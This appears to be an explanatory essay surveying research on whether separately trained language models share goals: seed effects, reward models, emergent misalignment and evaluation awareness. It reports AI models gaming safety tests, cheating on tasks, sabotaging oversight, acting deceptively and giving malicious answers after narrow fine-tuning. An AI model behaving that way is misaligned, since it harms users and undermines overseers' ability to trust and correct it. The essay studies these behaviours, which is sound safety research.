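Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained a small six-layer transformer 278 times, changing only the random seed. The training data describe 5,175 cities on a flat map through seven kinds of geometric statement. One kind gives the distance between two cities identified by code numbers, as in "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728". The model never receives a city's coordinates, but it can work out from the statements where the cities lie relative to one another.

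Fine-tuning then taught each model a new task. Given four cities, the model had to output the signed angle between the line from city 1 to city 2 and the line from city 3 to city 4. Answers within 10 degrees counted as correct. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test mixed cities from both groups, so a model needed to have placed them all on one map.

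The final pretraining losses of all 278 models were within 5% of each other. After fine-tuning, most models did well on the kind of question they had trained on, with a median accuracy of 0.89. On the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, where always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Yang and Park count a model as generalizing only if it scores above 0.205, and 62 of the 278 did. By the same calculation used for goal agreement, two models drawn at random would both pass or both fail about 65% of the time, though this measures agreement in a skill rather than a goal.

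Pretraining loss poorly predicted which models would generalize. Only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 best generalizers. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the models from checkpoints with the same pretraining loss, and accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

The fine-tuning seed mattered much less. When they fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 seeds each, the pretraining seed accounted for 90% of the variance in accuracy, but that figure is inflated because they chose the seven to span the whole range. With 43 randomly chosen models and ten fine-tuning seeds each, the share was 74%. The exceptions were models near the bar, one of which scored from 0.09 to 0.31 depending on the fine-tuning seed. BERT may also have been close to a boundary on the sentences where its copies disagreed, although this is a guess.

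Yang and Park also separated the effects of starting weights and training data, which the gem-and-line maze experiment could not do. Using ten seeds, they pretrained a model for every combination of one seed's starting weights and another's data order. A seed's original score predicted neither how its starting weights performed with other data orders nor how its data order performed with other starting weights. Each combination had only one run, but good generalization seems to have depended on the pairing, so a developer could not have picked good starting weights in advance.

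### Copying the representation or the answers

Yang and Park attribute the differences to the representation each model formed in pretraining, meaning the patterns of internal activity that stand for the cities. To test this, they ran a separate version of the experiment in which they changed the representation directly by feeding each city's true coordinates into the network. This raised accuracy on the mixed questions from 0.17 to 0.90. Shuffled coordinates, which gave each city a consistent but wrong position, left accuracy at 0.17. The network therefore benefited from the correct geometry, not just from a fixed label for each city.

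They then copied a good model's representation into a poor one. With $h_5(x;\theta)$ as the activity after the fifth layer when a model with weights $\theta$ reads text $x$, they trained the poor model to reduce

$$\lVert h_5(x;\theta)-h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}})\rVert^2 ,$$

the squared distance between its own activity and the good model's. They did this first on ordinary pretraining text and then throughout fine-tuning. Two poor models that had scored 0.10 and 0.07 rose to 0.28 and 0.27.

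Copying the good model's outputs did not have this effect. Yang and Park trained the same two poor models to match the good model's next-character probabilities, using the same text and the same number of steps. Both then scored 0.07. Giving the imitation five times as much weight raised this only to about 0.1. The poor models had already agreed with the good one on 81% of next characters, so they had little left to copy.

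A student model trained on the outputs of another company's model may learn to answer like that teacher on ordinary text and still generalize differently. Yang and Park compare their result with earlier work in which a teacher's outputs on unrelated subjects passed on its traits only when the teacher and student shared a base model.

Copying the good model's representation gave a poor model an accuracy of 0.28, well short of the 0.90 that the true coordinates produced. When Yang and Park stopped pulling a poor model towards the good one's representation during fine-tuning, its accuracy reached 0.20 and then fell to 0.13. They also could not find what makes a representation good. Simple measures of its geometry barely predicted how well a model would generalize.

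In one version of the experiment, Yang and Park pretrained models on data that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, then fine-tuned them on exactly those missing relations. None of the 25 runs met the threshold. The first stage of training constrained what came after, as it did in the maze agents whose early goals persisted.

### Repeating the test in Pythia

A six-layer model of a world of cities is very different from a commercial product, so Yang and Park turned to Pythia, the family of small language models whose retrained copies van der Wal and colleagues assembled. They used the versions with 160 million and 410 million parameters, which each have ten public pretraining runs.

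The fine-tuning data gave the city where each of 400 invented people lived and the country each city was in. It also included questions about the countries of 240 of these people. To name the countries of the other 160 in the test, the model had to combine two facts it had learned separately. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the ten smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the ten larger ones.

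Copying a representation worked here too. It raised the worst 160M model's accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40, while a control that pulled the model towards its own original representation reached only 0.26. Two weak 410M models rose from 0.28 and 0.37 to around 0.5. The copying had to target deep layers, since copying early ones added little beyond the control. Copying outputs again left accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, although the student's and teacher's next-token predictions matched 92% to 96% of the time.

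In their comparison of pretraining seeds, Yang and Park fine-tuned each of the ten models at each size with only one seed, so an unknown part of the range from 0.30 to 0.54 could come from fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning seed can change a model's measured safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two collections of harmless instructions, with five seeds for each combination of model and data. They then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model helped with. Fine-tuning raised this share substantially in every case, whatever the seed, even though the data contained none of the harmful examples that produce emergent misalignment. The size of the increase did vary between seeds. In the most extreme case, the share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, though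 some of that gap came from randomness in how the models generated their answers.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Companies that share a base model will usually fine-tune it on different data, which is a bigger change than a new seed. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the fine-tuning data of two models to compare the influence of the base model with that of the data. OLMo-7B is normally fine-tuned on Tulu-2, a set of conversations with an assistant, and T5-11B on Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks. They fine-tuned both base models on both datasets, with three seeds for each combination.

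They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, in which a model prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They scored each bias from −1 to 1 by comparing a model's answers with and without the misleading element, then measured the distance between the models' lists of 32 scores.

To see whether the models grouped by base model or by fine-tuning data, they calculated a *silhouette score*. For one model, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its own group and $b$ its average distance to those in the other group. Its silhouette is

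$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)} ,$$

and the score for a grouping is the average over all models. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means no grouping at all.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette (one score per bias) | Silhouette (one score per scenario) | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
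| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The distances are based on one score per bias. The base model clearly mattered more than the fine-tuning data. An algorithm that sorted the models into two groups without labels also separated them by base model, with two exceptions. But the silhouette score of 0.104 is low. Models with the same base were only about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, so they could still differ considerably.

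Some of those differences came from the seed, since certain biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Itzhak and colleagues therefore averaged the results across the three seeds and compared them with the publicly released version of each model, which was trained on the same instruction data. The correlations were moderate, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

Their fine-tuning method might also have increased the base model's influence. They used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of added ones. However, they found the same grouping in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fully fine-tuned. A harder problem is that OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and developer as well as in pretraining data, so the experiment shows that something about the base model shapes the biases, but not which difference is responsible.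 It also can't show whether a second pretraining run of OLMo would have produced the same biases as the first.

Fine-tuning data had a much larger effect on the opinions models express. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (*Value Drifts*, 2025) fine-tuned four Llama-3 and Qwen-3 base models on two datasets and tracked their stances on subjects such as immigration. A Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, became far more neutral, with the average probability of a neutral answer rising by 0.38. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, barely changed in neutrality and became more supportive of immigration. These results matched the training data, in which 72% of WildChat's examples on relevant topics were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Further training on people's preferences between answers usually changed little, because the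 preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same stance.

These results need not conflict. Bhatia and colleagues measured opinions on topics that their fine-tuning data covered, and the models picked up the opinions in the data. Instruction data probably cover resisting a misleading frame much less, so the base model's tendencies persist. If that is right, fine-tuning determines how a model behaves in the situations it directly covers, and pretraining has more influence over the rest, including most situations that a developer did not foresee.

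### Whether larger models grow more alike

If separate pretraining runs ended in nearly the same model, it would hardly matter whether two products shared a base. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five Pythia runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They compared the probabilities that two runs gave to each possible next token $s$ (a word or part of one), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

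$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)} ,$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

The runs went through four phases. For about 16 steps, they all gave nearly equal probability to every token. They then quickly grew more alike as they learned how common each token is. From about step 256 to step 2,000, they moved apart again as they began to use the context in different ways. After that, the larger models slowly grew more alike, while the smallest ones did not and ended about as far apart as they had started. All the models got better at prediction throughout, even while the runs were becoming less similar.

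This suggests that much larger models might agree even more, but 410 million parameters is tiny by current standards. Runs came to agree on common words and function words such as "the" and "of", but they disagreed more about nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they ended further apart than they were at the start of training. A model's choice of action probably depends more on the words where the runs differed.

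Convergence in word prediction also did not make the runs alike after fine-tuning. On Yang and Park's task about people and countries, the ten 410M runs had a wider range of results than the ten 160M runs, even though the larger models' predictions had converged more.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence that large models from different developers organise values in a similar way. It studied Olmo-3 and Qwen-3 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each of 66 values, it took the difference between a model's internal activity on answers that supported the value and on answers that opposed it, then used these differences to calculate how similar every pair of values was. The resulting maps of values had an average rank correlation of 0.84 across models and training methods, and every Olmo map had a correlation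 of at least 0.75 with every Qwen map. The maps also helped to predict which other values would change when a model was fine-tuned on one value, with a correlation of 0.45. Fine-tuning on the same value may therefore have similar side effects in separately pretrained models, though two models with similar maps can still prioritise values differently.

### From skills to goals

A shared base model is thus a common cause of similar behaviour, and separate pretraining can produce real differences even when the data are the same. But these studies measured skills, biases, opinions, harmful answers and word predictions, not goals, so applying their results to goals is an inference. For example, Yang and Park's poor generalizers get the angle wrong on mixed questions, which is a capability failure rather than a wrong goal.

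Experiments on *reward models* come somewhat closer. A reward model is a network, usually fine-tuned from a language model, that scores answers by how much people would prefer them. Developers use these scores as the reward to train another model. The scores determine what that model learns to pursue, though the reward model doesn't pursue anything itself.

A reward model's scores depend partly on its base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. They then had each model score every possible one-token answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. The Llama versions scored words about individual achievement higher, while the Gemma versions scored words about relationships higher. The base models already differed in this way before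 fine-tuning. When the reward models were trained on about 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap narrowed and then stopped closing. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of it, and even that many did not close the gap between either model and a third base model, Qwen.

Changing only the pretraining seed is enough to change which answers a reward model favours. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of T5 at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each copy with five seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. The 25 models in each group were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose differently more than half the time on both tasks where the researchers compared them. Reward models that shared a pretraining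 run agreed more often.

Reward models from different pretraining runs still had some errors in common. Eisenstein and colleagues used five such models to train language models. When the language models were rewarded for factually accurate summaries, all five reward models led to shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which are less likely to contain errors but also less informative. When they were rewarded for helpfulness, three of the five led to about half the answers being written as lists. Lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data, so the data gave little reason to favour them.

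These are flaws in the reward rather than goal misgeneralization, but they show that separate pretraining can make reward models disagree about most answers while leaving them vulnerable to the same exploit. A direct test for goals would be to fine-tune models from several pretraining runs, with several seeds each, on a task that fits both an intended goal and a proxy, and then record which goal each model pursues when the two require different behavior.

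## Language models fine-tuned on narrow harmful data

The closest test of this kind in language models began by accident. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they used 6,000 programming requests, each followed by vulnerable code that was not marked as bad. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised the Nazis, said that AIs should rule the world and advised a user who was tired of their husband to poison him.

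Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. *Nature* published their work in January 2026. The effect depended on what the code implied about its author. When they presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, most of the broad harmful behaviour disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

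The experiment's training data fit two rules. The narrow rule is to write insecure code when someone asks for code. The broad rule is to respond as a malicious character would, which includes writing insecure code. We can test which rule a model learned by asking it questions unrelated to code. If separate models learn the broad rule, we can then ask whether they learned the same malicious character.

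### Rates, models and seeds

The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly harmful answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The lower figure is the better guide because, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out, the researchers chose the eight questions after noticing that they produced interesting behaviour. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo was affected less than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini showed no effect unless the question asked for code.

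Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the GPT-4o result and then tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two random seeds. They scored each version's answers to 240 prompts on a scale from 0 to 10 and measured the gap between the two versions. Only two models, both with over 200 billion parameters, had a statistically significant gap with both seeds. Three more had a significant gap with only one seed. For one of these three, Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was 1.0 with one seed and 2.1 with the other, and only the larger was significant.

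Two seeds are too few to measure how much results vary between seeds, and a result can be significant with one seed but not the other even when the two results are similar. Still, most of these models seem to have learned only the narrow rule. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became more harmful. This may be partly because questions about harm and safety are closer to medical advice than to programming.

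Training length also mattered, as it did in the cheese-and-dish maze. In the insecure-code runs that led to broad harm, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before that harm became detectable.

Even models that have learned the broad rule don't follow it every time. If two models each gave harmful answers to 20% of questions, independently, they would both answer a given question harmfully 4% of the time. If each did so for 5.9% of questions, the overlap would be about 0.3%. The real overlap is probably higher, since some questions get harmful answers more often than others.

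### Evidence for a shared bad character

Some researchers have looked for the shared character inside the models. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a *direction* for harmfulness, researchers take the average activations on harmful answers and subtract the average on harmless ones:

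$$v=\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}} .$$

The result is an arrow from typical harmless activity to typical harmful activity. Pushing a model's activations along the arrow should make its answers more harmful, and removing the part that lies along it should make them less so. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two arrows line up:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert} .$$

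The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In a space with 5,000 dimensions, two vectors chosen at random will almost always have a cosine similarity within 0.05 of zero.

In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues extracted such directions from models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets. Similarities between the directions were mostly above 0.8, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which disputes how widely that figure applies. Soligo and colleagues studied one model family, Qwen2.5, and found that a direction from one fine-tuned model could also suppress harmful answers in another.

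The similarity extends to individual attention heads. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how far each head moved the model towards that copy's harmful direction. Three heads appeared in the top five of all three copies. If the rankings were random, the chance of even one such match would be about one in a thousand. When they replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model, the share of harmful answers fell from 39% to 23% for the medical copy, from 51% to 13% for the financial copy and from 42% to 11% for the sports copy.

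A *persona* is a character with consistent traits that a model can imitate because its pretraining text contained many such characters. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers reported a persona that seemed to drive emergent misalignment (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about subjects from health to car maintenance, with three seeds for each dataset. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one theme.

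Out of 2.1 million features, the researchers examined the 1,000 whose activation had increased most after fine-tuning. The one with the strongest effect responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing it in the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and reducing it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The change in this feature separated every harmful model they examined from every harmless one, including the models trained on code.

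*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that the shared character is present before fine-tuning. It identifies a small set of persona directions that four unrelated harmful domains share. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%. If pretraining has already built the character, all copies of a base model start with the same easy way to fit harmful data.

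Soligo and colleagues (2026) argued that models learn the broad solution more easily than the narrow one, which would be an inductive bias like image networks' preference for colour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues offer some support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). They varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning task to try to reach a different solution, but found no strong run that fitted the data as well while staying better aligned.

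In Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code runs, many models learned nearly the whole task before any broad harm appeared, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that the broad solution is easier. For medical advice, however, Schreiber and Goldstein found no checkpoint that kept at least 90% of the task without broad harm. Perhaps the broad solution is easier only when the training data already resemble the test questions.

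### Directions that do not match

Li, Dai and colleagues noticed that the datasets behind the high similarities were alike in form. In each one, a user asked for advice and the model gave bad advice. They therefore extracted directions from models trained on other kinds of data and compared them within the same base model:

| Base model | Training data compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
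| Olmo | medical advice and financial advice | +0.77 |
| Olmo | financial advice and insecure code | +0.18 |
| Olmo | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | +0.80 |
| Qwen | medical advice and the same medical content written as code | +0.46 |
| Qwen | medical advice and the aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The Qwen comparisons separate the effect of the training data's form from that of its content. Models trained on bad medical advice were closer to models trained on a stated liking for out-of-tune recorder solos than to models trained on the same medical content written as code. The form also changed the rate of harmful answers by about half on average.

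Li, Dai and colleagues then tested the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave harmful answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. A safety tool built from one harmful model could therefore make another worse, even when both came from the same base. The test covers only one pair of models, though, and the results would be easier to interpret alongside the effect of removing a random direction.

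They also found that the fine-tuned models' answers were less harmful the further a question lay from the training data in the base model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73. When they instead told base models to act evil, the average correlation was only −0.08. They conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch on an evil persona. But the correlation under the evil prompt varied widely between models, from −0.66 to +0.69. In Olmo, the prompt produced almost the same pattern as fine-tuning.

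Two directions can share a component even when their cosine similarity is low. If two arrows of length 1 each have a component of 0.3 in a common direction and are otherwise at right angles, their cosine similarity is only $0.3\times0.3=0.09$. Subtracting the average of harmless answers from the average of harmful ones also captures differences in style, and style differs a great deal between code and advice. A sparse autoencoder might pick out a shared component that the averages hide. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found something similar when it split the differences into several components. The main component for toxic text closely matched the second component for insecure code.

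This explanation fits the "toxic persona" feature but not the removal experiment. If the insecure-code direction contained a shared harmful component, removing it should have helped at least a little.

### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

Models that do similar amounts of harm can describe themselves in opposite ways. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one Qwen model separately on each of six harmful domains. They then showed each version descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned one, and asked which it resembled.

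The versions trained on financial, sports and medical advice chose the misaligned AI in 96% to 100% of trials, while those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned AI every time. Yet the security and legal versions were at least as harmful as most of the others. When the experimenters kept only the most harmful of ten answers to each question, 97% of the security version's and 92% of the legal version's were harmful, compared with 87% to 93% for the versions that chose the misaligned AI.

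Weckauff and colleagues call the first group "coherent" personas and the second "inverted" ones. They found the same split in another test, which showed each version one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The financial version picked its own very harmful answers 99% of the time, compared with 14% for the insecure-code version. The split also appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, though less sharply.

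The medical version's descriptions of itself differed from those of the security and legal versions. The difference between code and advice can't explain this, because all three were fine-tuned on advice. Internally, the versions didn't divide the same way, and the medical version's harmful direction had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 with those of the other two.

One possible explanation is the source of the data. The financial, sports and medical sets came from one research team, and the security and legal sets came from another, which had filtered out overtly harmful answers. A model trained only on subtle harm may be less likely to describe itself as openly bad. The second team also produced a medical set, and fine-tuning on it would help show whether the subject or the source matters. Weckauff and colleagues used only one seed, so retraining with other seeds would help show whether a model's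 self-description stays the same.

### Four model families, three times

The results so far mostly compare copies of one base model. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models on the same insecure code and on matching secure code. A judge model then rated how aligned their answers were, from 0 to 100:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
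|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

All four moved in the same direction, but by very different amounts. Some of the fall in the Qwen models may reflect confused answers rather than malicious ones, because both kinds of fine-tuning made their output much less coherent.

Costa and Vicente also had the models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different characters. After training on insecure code, all four gave more extreme ratings and were less consistent when they answered the same question again in the same role. For GPT-4o, the share of ratings at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code and to 48% after training on secure code. Costa and Vicente suggest that fine-tuning partly blurs the model's characters together instead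 of only selecting a bad one. When the original models were told to play toxic characters, their ratings for care and fairness fell, but those ratings stayed high in the models trained on insecure code.

A fall in an overall score is weak evidence of whether models have gone wrong in the same way. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets. They scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly on individual behaviours, and these differences are lost when all "harmful" answers are counted together.

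Evidence that models from different families change internally in similar ways is mixed. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examined four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In all four, harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and requests to ignore safety rules, and weakened those related to refusal and to being an assistant. But most of the features that changed had no obvious link to alignment, and the researchers chose which ones to test partly by looking for alignment-related themes. The strongest features in one Gemma model also led to different kinds of bad answers, such as delusions of grandeur and rigid views about gender.

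Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether an activation direction found in one model family would work in another. He fine-tuned four small models on the same insecure code and counted how many of their answers to 115 non-programming questions contained stray code. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced that count by 21 to 51, while random directions had almost no effect in three of the four models. Subtracting a direction translated from another family's activations reduced the count by up to 46, but random directions worked about as well in this test, so it gave no evidence of a shared cause. Stray code is also a poor measure of malice, and his translation method could detect only linear relationships.

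### Similar data, similar base

The conflicting results mostly make sense if harmful models are similar because they share a base model and have similar training data. Fine-tuning copies of one model on different kinds of bad advice produces nearly the same direction in each copy, and the effect depends on many of the same attention heads. The similarity is weaker when the advice is written as code, and it mostly disappears when the training data is insecure code. When different base models are fine-tuned on the same data, answers can get worse in every model family, but there is no sign yet of a common direction.

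This account is incomplete, because the "toxic persona" feature appeared both in GPT-4o models trained on code and in those trained on advice, and the opposite self-descriptions appeared among models that were all trained on advice. "Form" is also an imprecise word for what differs between datasets. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misaligned models seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but that much of this apparent recovery was due to the length of the answers. Some of the similarity between models trained on advice could have a similarly superficial cause, such as a shared tone.

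For companies that build on the same base model, the most worrying case is thus training on the same kind of bad data. If two of them bought advice data from the same careless supplier, their models could develop much the same fault. If one company's data contained bad advice and the other's contained bad code, both models might become harmful, but a method for detecting or correcting the fault in one could fail on the other.

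### Is a persona a goal?

These findings concern how models answer questions, and it isn't obvious that answering in a particular way amounts to having a goal. A system with the goal of harming people should take opportunities to do so, but the original insecure-code model usually didn't. It gave harmful answers to a minority of harmless questions, and it refused when the researchers asked for a napalm recipe. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine that such models are "not coherent".

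Small changes to a question can also reverse the behaviour. Li, Dai and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of eight standard questions, which left their meaning almost unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average harmfulness of the answers to a question varied by 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. An agent with the goal of causing harm would have no reason to behave differently because of a few random tokens.

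These models don't clearly have a misgeneralized goal under the agent-or-device definition used for the grid agents. A rule such as "sometimes answer like a villain from fiction" explains the answers at least as well as "maximise harm", and it fits the napalm refusal better. Most of the tests also ask for a single reply, so a model has no chance to pursue a goal over several steps.

A persona could still lead to goals once a model can act, because a model that imitates a character who wants power may also imitate the steps that character would take to get it. Wang and colleagues found a hint of this in a model trained to cheat on real coding problems. It scored zero on their main test of harmful answers, but its "toxic persona" feature was more active, and it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, which looks more like pursuing a goal than praising Nazis does.

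Models with the same persona feature might still pursue different goals. In the OpenAI experiments, models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. The feature was active in both groups, so finding it in two models would not be enough to predict what either would do with real power.

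## Released models from different developers in the same tests

The AI systems that people use come from companies that each choose their own data, architecture and training methods. Comparing released models is therefore the most realistic way to test whether separately trained systems share a wrong goal, but it is the least controlled. A company usually releases one trained version of a model, so outsiders can't tell which of its behaviors would reappear if it were retrained. They also rarely know what the training rewarded, which makes it hard to tell a proxy goal from an intended one.

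### Threatened models in invented scenarios

Anthropic developed a popular test that places a model in a fictional scenario that threatens its goals or its continued operation. If models from several companies misbehaved in the same scenario, that might suggest, but would not prove, that they share a goal such as self-preservation. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, ran this test on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI.

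The lab found that the Chinese models' *evaluation awareness*, their recognition that they are in a test rather than in real use, rose within a few months from almost none to nearly the level of American models. This makes the test harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 scored close to 80%, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

A model that recognises it is being tested might behave well for that reason, or it might treat the scenario as a story and play its part. Either response could make models from different companies look alike in the test, whatever they would do outside it.

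Telling a model that it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour, and the size of the change can differ between models from the same developer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), a forum author, gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts and Fable 5.1 in 57%. With an added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rates were 7% and 53%. Fable 5.1 therefore cheated about 1.7 times as often as Fable 5.2 without the line, and more than seven times as often with it. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and the author calls the results very tentative.

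Anthropic's own tests raise the same problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during an automated audit. Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

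A scenario's instructions can also create behaviour that looks like a shared goal. When Apollo Research, a safety lab, tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it found that goals in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) significantly influenced how deceptive the model was. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that some of these prompts told the model that a given goal was its only one. Models that follow such an instruction too literally might all misbehave in the same way, even if they have no lasting goal in common.

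### Preferences that grow more alike

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 18 open and 5 proprietary language models directly which of two outcomes they would prefer. The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

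They turned these choices into scores, much as the Elo system did for the maze agents. Each outcome has a utility drawn from a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. Let $d$ be the mean for $x$ minus the mean for $y$, and let $s^2$ be the sum of the two variances. The model prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\Phi(d/s)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model picks the outcome with the higher mean about 84% of the time.

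Larger models had more consistent preferences. The chance of a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, fell below 1% in the largest models. On open-ended questions, the largest models chose the outcome with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between every two models' lists of utilities and found that more capable models had more similar lists, including models from different families. This result, which they call *utility convergence*, is the most relevant to shared goals. They suspect that pretraining on overlapping data causes it. The similar maps of values that Liu, Bhatia and colleagues found in Olmo and Qwen models are consistent with this.

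Some of the convergence could come from better measurement, though. Random noise in two sets of scores makes them look less alike than they are. For correlations, which are closely related to cosine similarity, the standard formula is

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2},$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the shares of the variation in each set that are not noise. If the true correlation between two models is 0.8, the observed one is 0.40 when half of the variation is noise and 0.72 when a tenth is. Since larger models answer more consistently, their preferences would seem to converge even if the true similarity did not change.

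### How much depends on the question

A common criticism of such experiments is that the preferences shift with the wording. Swapping the two options controls for their order, but not for other changes in wording or the lack of a "no preference" option. An indifferent model still has to choose, so a habit of choosing one kind of phrase could look like a value.

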